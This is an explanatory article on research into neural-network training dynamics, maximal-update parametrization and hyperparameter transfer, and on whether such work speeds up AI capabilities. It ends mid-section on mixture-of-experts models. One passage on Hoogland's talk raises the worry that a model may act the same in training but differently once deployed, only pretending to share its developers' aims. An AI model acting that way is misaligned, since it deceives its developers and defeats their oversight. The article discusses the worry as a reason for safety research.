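# Capabilities acceleration from research on training dynamics and scaling

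## What is research on training dynamics, and how can it speed up AI?

Training dynamics are the changes in a neural network's weights, internal activations and error as it learns. Researchers study them to explain why networks behave as they do and to predict what a network will be like before training it. Some of these researchers are motivated by AI safety. But the same knowledge can make training cheaper and more reliable, and a company that trains more cheaply can afford a stronger model. Work intended to improve safety may therefore bring powerful AI closer, and people in the field disagree about how concerning this is.

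### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical operations with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance.

Each training step begins with a forward pass: a batch of text runs through the network layer by layer and comes out as predictions. The training program then computes the loss, a number for how badly the network predicted the tokens that really came next. For a language model this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token, averaged over the batch. A probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% a loss of 3.0. A backward pass then works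 back through the layers to find the gradient, which is, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, moves the weights so as to lower the loss. In its simplest form the update is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In one training step, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The next step uses a new batch of data. *Apertus* (2025) describes the Swiss AI Initiative's open language model, whose larger version took about 1.1 million such steps, with batches of 8.4 million tokens at first and 16.8 million later.

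The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, and each step overshoots if it is too high. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that in plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, the weights swing wider with every step once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Batch size and the scale of the random initial weights are also hyperparameters.

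Two more hyperparameters fix the network's shape. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer, which sets the size of its weight matrices. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has about 12 × depth × width² parameters, leaving aside the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Doubling the depth doubles this count, and doubling the width quadruples it. The smaller Apertus model has 32 layers of width 4,096, and the larger one has 80 layers of width 8,192. The larger model's peak learning rate was less than a tenth of the smaller one's. A setting that works at one size may be a bad choice at another, which is a large part of why training big models is hard.

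### What a run costs

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications. The usual estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass adds four more, two for the gradient passed to the layer below and two for the gradient of the weight itself. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Apertus team measured 723 tokens per second on each of 4,096 graphics processors, and at that speed the whole run would take about 59 days.

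The estimate omits some of the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, because that compute is a small share of the total unless the text window is very long compared with the width of the network. It also assumes a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only active parameters. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, so counting all of them would make the estimate about thirty times too high. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from a score, must also be counted separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating the answers and another for checking them against a reference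 copy of the model, and applies the full factor of 6 only to the learning step.

### What the field studies, and why

Anyone with access to a training run can record every weight, gradient and loss value in it. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because training involves billions of numbers that interact nonlinearly, on data that nobody can describe simply. So researchers mostly look for regularities in aggregate quantities. One such quantity is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In experiments where each step uses the whole dataset, sharpness climbs and then hovers near 2 divided by the learning rate, the threshold above which gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss would diverge. Training doesn't diverge there because the weights' oscillations push them back towards flatter regions.

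Other regularities are more immediately useful. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a team can double both the batch size and the learning rate, halve the number of steps, and get nearly the same training path. There are also rules for adjusting settings to a network's width, the best known of which is maximal-update parametrization. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports fits in which doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as neither data nor training time was the bottleneck. Nobody can yet derive the exponent in this relationship from first principles in realistic settings.

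Simon and thirteen colleagues from universities and research institutes want to turn such findings into a theory they call learning mechanics. Their scientific reason is that engineering success often comes before the theory that explains it. Steam engines led to thermodynamics, which explained far more than engines, and a theory of artificial learning might likewise help explain brains. Their practical reasons are better performance from the same compute and data, faster training, and less trial and error in choosing hyperparameters. On safety, they argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. They also hope to provide a firmer basis for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside a trained network. How much theory has helped practice so far is disputed.

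Hoogland (2025) makes the safety case more fully in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He also starts with steam, describing a boiler explosion that killed ten people in Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves and pressure tests, but people did not understand why engines fail until decades later. Hoogland compares AI today to the stage of valves and tests. Developers know that more compute and data will lower the loss, but they predict specific capabilities much less well. Two models can also behave identically on everything in training but differently in use, which is the worry about a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. A theory linking training data to internal structure, and structure to behaviour, could help distinguish such models.

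Hoogland acknowledges that this knowledge doesn't divide naturally into capabilities and safety. Reinforcement learning produces reasoning ability when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematics problems, and a better-behaved assistant when it comes from human preferences. As he puts it, "alignment techniques are just deep learning techniques with different data." Simon and colleagues also treat the two together, listing less hyperparameter tuning and rigorous foundations for safety work in the same sentence as benefits a useful theory would deliver.

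### Four routes to stronger models

Research of this kind can strengthen models in four ways, and the Apertus run offers examples of three of them.

The most direct way to speed up AI is to reach the same loss with less compute. The team tried changes to the optimizer, the activation function (the nonlinear operation inside each layer) and other parts of the recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones at 3 billion. The new recipe matched the final loss of a well-tuned standard model with 30–40% fewer tokens, which at a fixed model size saves roughly the same share of compute. The team also replayed the early training data of OLMo2, another open model, and the new recipe needed 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. Nobody ran the comparison at 70 billion parameters, so the saving in the 70-billion-parameter run is an extrapolation.

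Training runs can also fail, which wastes compute. The team expected trouble at this scale but saw no major loss spikes, which are sudden rises in loss that can ruin a run. Late in training, they switched to a coarser number format that raised speed by about 26%, but the loss jumped after about 300 billion tokens and they switched back. If they discarded all the training done in that format, they lost about 2% of the run, or 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That is more than twice what *UberWeb* estimates for training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Knowing beforehand which shortcuts are safe would let developers use those and avoid wasting compute on the others.

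Finding good settings also takes compute. Each of the trials at 1.5 billion parameters used 100 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula above, so the full run took as much compute as 7,000 of them. Repeating a run that large to tune a 70-billion-parameter model is impractical, so developers tune small proxy models and hope that the settings carry over. Research can supply rules for when and how they do. The Apertus team had no time to work out such rules for the learning rate. They suspect that they set it too low, since the larger model didn't show the usual improvement when they reduced the rate at the end of training. If they are right, a run that otherwise went well produced a weaker model than it could have.

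The remaining route is prediction. A developer who can forecast the loss of a large run from small ones can drop bad designs early and decide whether the large run is worth its price. Developers also use forecasts to split a budget between a bigger model and more data, which was one of the main uses Kaplan and colleagues had for their formulas. If a forecast is wrong, it misdirects as much compute as it would have saved by being right.

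Saving compute makes a model stronger only if the developer puts the savings back into training. A team that needs a third less compute to reach a given loss can keep the savings, or it can use its original compute budget to reach a lower loss.

Researchers compare such improvements using the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) introduced this measure for enhancements added after training, defining it by how much extra training compute would have brought the same benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) applies it to training methods. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C divided by f, the gain is f. For example, if a new optimizer brings a model to a given loss with 10²³ operations where the old one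 took 2 × 10²³, the gain is 2, and adopting it is like doubling the developer's supply of chips. The gain may differ between small and large runs.

### Why faster progress can count as a cost

Research is dual-use here if it can advance both safety and general capabilities. General capabilities are a model's skills at ordinary tasks, such as reasoning and acting in typical environments. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write that trying to improve a measure of safety can make a model safer without making it more able in other ways, or can raise its safety score by making it better at everything. They call the rise in general ability in the second case a capabilities externality. Their examples include training on user preferences, since users prefer smarter models, and work on truthfulness, since a model that knows more can say more true things.

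A capabilities externality can be large and still have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. The effect on timing depends on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the work. If a safety group publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training, and another laboratory would have published the same method two months later, the group has brought the method forward by two months. The method saves the same amount of compute whoever publishes it. Counterfactual acceleration is harder to estimate when later work builds on the method, because that work may also arrive sooner.

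Speeding up AI by even a few months could be a loss because safety research needs time. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, each advance in capability leaves less time to find out. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that safety researchers should leave general capabilities work to others and use the results. They reason that greater intelligence can make a system more careful or more dangerous, so its net effect on safety is unclear, and that general capabilities already attract plenty of researchers.

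Some people disagree because they think certain safety problems only appear in capable systems, so someone has to build those systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already enough important and neglected problems to work on. Others want the most careful developers to stay ahead, but Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt this plan because it requires a large and lasting lead. Still others think the risk is low and that delay is harmful because people die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

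Another objection comes from within the safety community. The forum essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* grants that slower progress gives people more time. But it argues that nearly any work on AI can look like acceleration, and that researchers have become afraid to publish even work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On this view, the field makes itself less effective in exchange for "a minor slowdown in AI progress". The strength of the objection depends on how minor the slowdown is. Withholding a result on training dynamics also keeps it from other safety researchers, so doing so is probably a mistake if it delays powerful AI by a few days, but seems much easier to justify if the delay is closer to a year.

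## How does maximal-update parametrization work?

Settings tuned on a small proxy model often fail on a large one because, under the usual setup, the best learning rate changes with width. Maximal-update parametrization (muP) is a set of rules that scale the initial weights and learning rates with width so that every layer keeps learning at a stable rate. If the rules work, the best settings stay roughly the same as width grows and carry over to the large model. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer.

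### Why the best learning rate moves

A parametrization is a rule for changing hyperparameters as a network's width changes. Deep learning software usually defaults to standard parametrization, which gives wider layers smaller initial weights so that signals start at a sensible size, and trains all layers with the same learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained small image classifiers this way at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. The narrowest network's best rate made training diverge or nearly diverge on the widest network.

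Transformers have the same problem. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested plain transformers, among other models, in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*. Under standard parametrization, the best learning rate on their grid was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024. Under muP, the best base rate, from which the rules compute each layer's rate, was 1.0 at all three widths.

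### Counting sizes

Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results, where n is the width:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every input has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and their sum grows only as √n, where n is the width. Standard initialization gives each weight a size of about 1/√n, which keeps the output's size near 1 at any width.

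The changes made by a training step are not random in this way. The gradient for a weight is the input it multiplies times the gradient at the unit's output. Adam, which in a variant called AdamW is the most common optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. So every weight moves by about the learning rate η, and only the direction depends on the gradient. With a single training example, the weights on positive inputs all move one way and the weights on negative inputs all move the other way. When the same input comes through again, every term therefore pushes the output in the same direction:

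change in output ≈ η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ η × n

Nothing cancels, so the change grows as n. To keep it the same at every width, the learning rate has to shrink as 1/n.

For example, a learning rate of 0.001 at width 256 changes the output by about 0.001 × 256 ≈ 0.26 in one step, or about a quarter of its size. At width 4,096, the same rate changes it by about 4.1, or about four times its size. Because the network is 16 times wider, muP divides the rate by 16 to get 0.0000625, which brings the change back to about 0.26.

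Other parts of the network need different rules. The embedding layer turns each token into n numbers by looking up a row in a table. The lookup doesn't sum across the width, so each number moves by about η however wide the network is, and the learning rate can stay constant. The output layer adds up n hidden values to score each possible next token, so its learning rate shrinks as 1/n. Its initial weights must also be smaller than usual, because training changes the hidden values in directions that line up with the output weights, and those changes add up without cancelling.

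Attention compares a query with a key, each a list of d numbers, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Transformers usually divide this sum by √d, which is the right scale when the two lists are unrelated. But training makes queries and keys correlated, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and muP divides by d instead.

| Part of the network | Initial size of each weight | Learning rate under Adam | Going from width 256 to 4,096 |
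|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant | no change |
| Hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/n | weights 4 times smaller, rate 16 times smaller |
| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n | weights 16 times smaller, rate 16 times smaller |
| Attention scores | divide by d, not √d | (no weights of their own) | if d also grows 16-fold, divide by 16 times as much, not 4 times |

In the example, the wide model would train its embedding at a learning rate of 0.001 and its hidden and output layers at 0.0000625. Standard parametrization can't do this because it uses a single learning rate for all layers. A rate of 0.001 would disrupt the hidden layers, while 0.0000625 would train the embedding 16 times too slowly. Yang and colleagues therefore expected muP to beat standard parametrization even when that single rate was tuned, and it did in their test with a transformer of width 8,192.

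Published versions of the table often look different. Under Adam, multiplying a layer's output by a constant and dividing its initial weights and learning rate by the same constant leaves training unchanged, so many implementations put the output layer's 1/n into a fixed multiplier. The rules also depend on the optimizer. With plain stochastic gradient descent, muP keeps the hidden layers' learning rate constant and raises the input layer's learning rate in proportion to n.

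Keeping updates the same size doesn't prove that the best learning rate will stay the same. Yang and colleagues offer an analogy with the central limit theorem. The sum of n random numbers, divided by √n, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, so the best value of any multiplier on the rescaled sum also approaches a fixed value. But transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger ones. Yang and colleagues observed this in their experiments and left the explanation to future work. Seo and colleagues credit a 2026 paper by Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, though the proof covers only linear networks.

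### The transfer experiments

Yang and colleagues set up each large model in muP, tried many settings on a small version, and copied the best ones to the large model without tuning it directly.

A translation experiment compared this kind of transfer with direct tuning of a 40-million-parameter model. The same amount of compute allowed either 5 trials on that model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. The team repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile (35.27 against 33.62), so transfer helped mostly by avoiding bad outcomes.

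BERT-large is a 350-million-parameter language model, and its proxy had about 13 million parameters. The team trained the proxy with 256 combinations of settings for 100,000 steps each, which took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 with the copied settings, compared with 1.731 with those from Megatron, an established implementation. Copying settings from the proxy without muP made training diverge.

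The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Its proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. Tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model. By the formula for training compute in the previous section, that would be enough for about twelve proxy runs on the full training data, or many more on part of it.

The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 when the team retrained GPT-3 with its original settings, and it performed comparably to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across their evaluations. But the tuned model and the retrained baseline also differed in other ways. The baseline mistakenly used a different method of representing word positions in attention. Numerical problems also forced the team to train the muP model with 32-bit numbers, while the baseline used 16-bit ones, and they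 lacked the resources for a rerun. So the experiment is good evidence that settings from a tiny model can work at 6.7 billion parameters, but weaker evidence that muP produced the better loss.

Yang and colleagues expected the best learning rate and schedule, Adam's other settings, the scale of the initial weights, and any constant multipliers to transfer from small models to large ones. They did not expect this of settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step), because the best values for these depend on how much data there is as well as the size of the model.

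The theory covers transfer only across width. The evidence for transfer across depth, batch size, text length and training time comes from experiments with transformers, where it generally worked above certain minimums, such as a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. Transfer across depth was the least reliable. The best scale for the initial weights shifted with the number of layers, and transfer across depth failed altogether in transformers that normalize after each block instead of before it.

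### Extending the rules to depth

Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. With more blocks there are more additions, so researchers have tried shrinking each one according to the number of blocks L:

new total = old total + block output / L^α

Ordinary muP has no such factor. Greg Yang and co-authors argued in 2023 that α = 0.5 works best in practice, but that no α lets settings really transfer across depth. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues found that settings can transfer across depth with α = 1. They call the resulting rules CompleteP.

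A block that multiplies its input by two weights illustrates their explanation. When a training step changes both weights, the output changes by a part proportional to each weight's change and a part proportional to the product of the two changes. To keep the network's total change steady as it gets deeper, the weights' changes must scale as L^(α−1). The proportional part then has size 1/L, and the product part has size L^(α−2). At α = 1, both shrink equally fast. At α = 0.5, the product part shrinks faster by a factor of √L, so in a network of 100 blocks it is ten times weaker relative to the proportional part. As depth grows, the network then behaves more like a linear approximation of itself, which researchers call lazy learning, and settings tuned on a shallow network no longer suit it.

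In short runs with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial scale stable across depths. The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token tables. At the most efficient shape, with 32 layers, CompleteP matched muP's loss with 11.8% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.13. At 179 layers it needed 34.4% less compute, a gain of about 1.5, but that shape is inefficient. Even with CompleteP, the 179-layer model's loss was 2.330, worse than the 2.302 that ordinary muP reached with 32 layers. The team fitted its scaling law to only three model sizes, so it is unknown whether the 11.8% reduction would hold in a frontier run.

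Many developers make their models about 100 times as wide as they are deep, a ratio that Kaplan and colleagues had found to be best under standard parametrization. Dey and colleagues argue that deep models did badly in that comparison partly because their settings were wrong. With CompleteP, a model about 12 times as wide as it was deep came within 1% of the best loss.

### Low precision and shared attention heads

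Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits, but these numbers cover a narrow range, and values outside it overflow or round to zero. MuP controls how the sizes of signals grow with width but does not set the sizes themselves. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024) combines muP with unit scaling, which puts a constant factor into every operation so that weights, activations and gradients all start with a typical size of 1, near the middle of the available range. About 70% of the computation in the transformer blocks' matrix multiplications could then use 8-bit numbers without further adjustment.

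The team trained models of about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and the 8-bit runs did not end with significantly higher loss. In smaller experiments, nine runs that varied only the learning rate were enough to get close to the best loss, whereas searches with ordinary muP typically take hundreds of runs. However, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well on benchmarks as one trained with standard parametrization and a learning rate borrowed from Llama 3. If a developer already knows a good learning rate for a given size, muP may not improve the model much.

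Grouped-query attention needed a different repair. Many recent models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, save memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, found that under ordinary muP the best learning rate shifted with the amount of sharing. When r query heads share each key and value head, they derive a learning rate for the key and value weights of

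(1 + √r) / 2n

Without sharing, r is 1 and the formula gives the usual 1/n. With r = 8 it gives 1.9/n, so these weights should learn almost twice as fast as the rest. Chickering and colleagues still advise caution, because transfer between models with different amounts of sharing was noisy even with the new rule.

The original rules had passed the coordinate check, the usual test for a correct muP implementation. It measures whether activations change by the same amount at every width during the first few training steps. A model with grouped-query attention can pass even if one layer's weights learn at the wrong rate, because changes from earlier layers hide the error.

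Seo and colleagues found the reverse in hybrid models that combine attention with state-space layers, which need less computation than attention on long texts. These layers break the mathematical conditions behind muP, and the models failed the coordinate check. Yet under the original muP rules, the best learning rate stayed the same from width 256 to width 2,048. A version that other researchers had derived for state-space layers did worse, and its best learning rate drifted. The learning rates tested were coarsely spaced, about a factor of three apart, and many of the runs were short. Even so, passing the coordinate check is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for the best learning rate to transfer across widths.

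### Do muP's assumptions hold during training?

The 1/n rule assumes that a weight update aligns with the inputs, so that its effects add up without cancelling. This is exactly true for one training example, but real batches contain many. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) measured this alignment during language-model training and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start.

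The reason is interference between examples. An update changes the output for a given token partly through that token's own contribution, which lines up with the input, and partly through the contributions of the other tokens in the batch. Each of these other contributions is weaker by a factor of about √n, where n is the layer's width, but B of them add up at random to about √B times the size of one. Together they dominate when the batch is much larger than the width. The batches in these experiments had about a million tokens, and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are similar enough to keep the alignment high, but this similarity fades.

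Once the alignment has gone, a wide network's weights should change by the same percentage at each step as a narrow network's, but muP makes them change by less. In the example above, muP divides the learning rate by 16 and the initial weights by 4, so the percentage change at each step is 4 times smaller. This works for the first part of training but is too small a change for the rest.

Weight decay can make up the difference. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth caused by updates, after which the percentage change per step depends only on the product of the two settings. In the default version of AdamW, muP's lower learning rate also lowers this product, so the wide network keeps learning too slowly. With "independent" weight decay, the developer raises the decay setting by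 the same factor that muP lowers the learning rate. This leaves the product unchanged, so narrow and wide networks settle at the same percentage change per step. When Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with the default.

Blake and colleagues had already seen this in practice. They reproduced the strong transfer of *Tensor Programs V* in its original setup, which used a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. In a normal Llama setup, the best learning rate drifted with width until they switched to independent weight decay and removed the trainable parameters from the normalization layers. Weight decay, which Yang and colleagues had listed as not transferable, therefore seems to be part of what makes transfer work.

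Kosson and colleagues argue that muP's remaining benefit is that it keeps updates small early in training, much like warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. They tested this by dropping muP's scaling and adding warmup. Extending ordinary linear warmup to half the run didn't restore transfer. An extra exponential warmup gave good results, although it sometimes needed tuning and handled high learning rates less well.

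Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which components of muP explain its advantage. They started from a version of standard parametrization in which every layer's learning rate already shrinks as 1/n. MuP differs from this baseline in four ways: the learning rates of the embedding and of the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these differences, at widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters.

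Kalra and Barkeshli found that changing only the embedding's learning rate, from 1/n to constant, made standard parametrization transfer about as well as muP. Making the opposite change to muP brought back unstable training. Slowing the embedding's learning early in a muP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher. The initial size of the output weights had almost no effect, probably because warmup compensates for it. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each configuration once, on one dataset and at one depth, so the finding needs checking in other settings.

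It also fits poorly with Blake and colleagues' results. They found that the embedding worked best with a learning rate that shrinks as 1/√n. With this rule, a model of width 2,048 matched the loss of a model twice as wide with a constant rate. The 16 combinations include only 1/n and constant rates, so they don't rule out something in between. The evidence that 1/n is too low for the embedding is stronger than the evidence that a constant rate is best.

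The two accounts of muP's benefit also differ on weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the most stable setups transferred well without it, and that adding it didn't fix unstable ones. When they increased the training data in proportion to model size, as developers usually do, more weight decay made the loss more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate. They suspect that nobody yet has the right rule for scaling weight decay in this case. Both teams could be partly right, since a run can have a badly trained embedding, a loss of alignment, or both.

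### Was the theory necessary?

Other parametrizations also seem to let settings transfer across width, although Yang and colleagues argued that only muP should. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that giving each layer its own scaling rule for the learning rate improved every parametrization they tried, and that earlier assumptions about alignment would often have excluded the best rules. Kalra and Barkeshli's one-line correction to standard parametrization is another alternative. Developers can also skip the derivation, measure the best learning rate at several small model sizes and fit a curve, but the measurements take a lot of compute and the curve may not hold for larger models.

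Theory has also misled people. The claim that settings can't transfer across depth was wrong, at least for the models Dey and colleagues tested. The special rules for state-space layers did worse than the general rules they were meant to improve on, apparently because they were derived from assumptions that don't hold in real models.

But the later findings depend on the theory more than they might seem to. Kalra and Barkeshli's baseline already includes the 1/n rule for hidden layers, so their result doesn't show that this rule is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that shrinking a single learning rate for the whole network would leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained, and this turned out to be the fault that mattered most. Testing 16 combinations was feasible because muP had narrowed the possible differences to four.

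The rules that account for most of the benefit are simple enough that a well-resourced laboratory could probably have found them by varying each layer's learning rate on small models. If so, the theory brought cheaper training forward only by the time that search would have taken, which none of these experiments measures.

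## Who has adopted maximal-update parametrization, and what did it save?

Several developers of open models have reported using muP. For the largest commercial models, the public evidence is one brief description of a similar method and a few circumstantial clues. Even when a developer certainly used muP, the saving depends on how it would otherwise have chosen its settings.

### Open models

Cerebras, which makes AI chips and trains models on them, has one of the clearest records of adopting maximal-update parametrization (muP). *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* (Dey, Anthony and Hestness, 2024) reports that the company has adopted muP and cites results from its Cerebras-GPT and BTLM-3B models.

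According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the Falcon team tried a range of learning rates during warmup and kept the one with the lowest loss at the end of it. The developer switched to muP for the later Falcon-H1, but evidently kept tuning. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) uses the half-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1 as a strong baseline because it comes with 35 extensively tuned muP multipliers.

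It is hard to say how common muP is. The Cerebras guide says adoption has been limited because the mathematics is complex and the rules are hard to implement. Eight months later, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) called muP widely adopted for training language models, citing seven works, including *Tensor Programs V* itself. Both descriptions could be fair, since a handful of published adopters is a lot for a theoretical method but a small share of the teams that train language models.

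### Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) contains two sentences on MetaP, a technique for setting hyperparameters such as each layer's learning rate and initialization scale. Meta found that the chosen values transferred well across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens.

MetaP's name suggests a connection to muP, which sets the same quantities, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention muP. Meta also claims that settings transfer across more dimensions than the original muP theory covers. If MetaP is a version of muP, Meta has used it on models far larger than those in public tests. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice* (Chickering, 2025) puts the largest public validation of muP at 13 billion. Meta didn't publish MetaP's rules or compare it with another way of choosing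 settings, so outsiders can't estimate what it saved.

### GPT-4 and Grok

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes *Tensor Programs V* in its reference list. Blake and colleagues read its inclusion without a direct citation as a hint that OpenAI used muP. The report cites the paper only in a block of 34 works, attached to a remark about recent interest and progress in language models.

The GPT-4 report describes a problem that muP could have solved. OpenAI says that extensive tuning was not feasible for a run that large, so it developed "optimization methods that have very predictable behavior across multiple scales". It then forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. According to the Cerebras guide, scaling laws fit muP models more tightly than standard ones, which would help with such forecasts. But other methods might also have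 worked, and OpenAI's explanation of the forecast cites five works on scaling but not *Tensor Programs V*. OpenAI does not disclose the training method, giving competition and safety as its reasons.

The people involved are better evidence. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI wrote *Tensor Programs V*, and OpenAI credits four of the ten authors as contributors to GPT-4. Three of those four, Jakub Pachocki, Nick Ryder and Szymon Sidor, helped monitor the training run. So OpenAI certainly knew the method firsthand, though this doesn't show that the company used it.

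The evidence that Grok uses muP is similar. Greg Yang, the paper's first author, later moved to xAI, which develops Grok. Blake and colleagues point out that Grok's released code contains multipliers that suggest muP. Such multipliers are a common way to implement muP's rules, but a developer could include them for other reasons. Chickering, who works on muP, calls reports that several large frontier laboratories use it "anecdotal rumors".

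### The rival method: fitting a formula

The main alternative to muP is to fit a formula to the best learning rates of small models, as DeepSeek did for its first language model in 2024.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches directly in January 2026, using mixture-of-experts models. For the fitted formula, they trained models of 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, choosing from seven learning rates. They extrapolated each model's loss to longer training and fitted

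best learning rate ∝ parameters^(−0.22) × tokens^(−0.35)

Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. For muP, they searched for the best learning rate and initial scale on a 2-billion-parameter proxy model. They then used published rules, including CompleteP's rule for depth, to transfer these settings across width, depth, weight decay and training length.

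They trained two target models on 500 billion tokens with each method. One had 4 billion parameters and the other 12 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active. The fitted learning rate gave better benchmark scores at both sizes. They then trained both versions of the smaller model on another 100 billion tokens of high-quality data while lowering the learning rate. The fitted-rate version scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 42.2% for the muP version. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

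Zhou and colleagues attribute this result partly to changes in the transformer since 2022. Their models normalize queries and keys before attention multiplies them. With this step, activations under standard parametrization didn't blow up as width increased. When the team calculated attention scores without it, the scores grew with width, as *Tensor Programs V* had described. They also tuned separate learning rates for the embedding, output, hidden and routing weights, and found almost no improvement over a single rate. This conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that the embedding's rate matters most, although the harm from an embedding that learns too slowly should grow with width and may have been small in these models.

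The comparison is weaker evidence against muP than it first appears. The 4-billion-parameter target is at most twice as wide as the 2-billion-parameter proxy, so the test depended more on the rule for longer training than on muP's width rules. Weight decay may also have put muP at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues write that they changed it in proportion to the learning rate. If they meant that literally, the muP models didn't have the best available setup, because Kosson and colleagues got good transfer by raising weight decay as the learning rate fell. The experiments covered only mixture-of-experts models and one type of learning-rate schedule. Still, they show that a competent team can do without muP and lose nothing measurable, at least up to 12 billion parameters.

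### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. muP can handle the change in architecture when the number of experts changes, but its width rules don't cover the resulting change in how many tokens each expert processes.

*Complete-muE* (Peng, Dibua and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into two steps. The first matches a dense layer to a mixture-of-experts layer with the same total active width, in which every expert is active. Routers usually average the experts' outputs. If *a* experts are active, this would make each expert's update *a* times too small. Multiplying the routed output by *a* corrects this.

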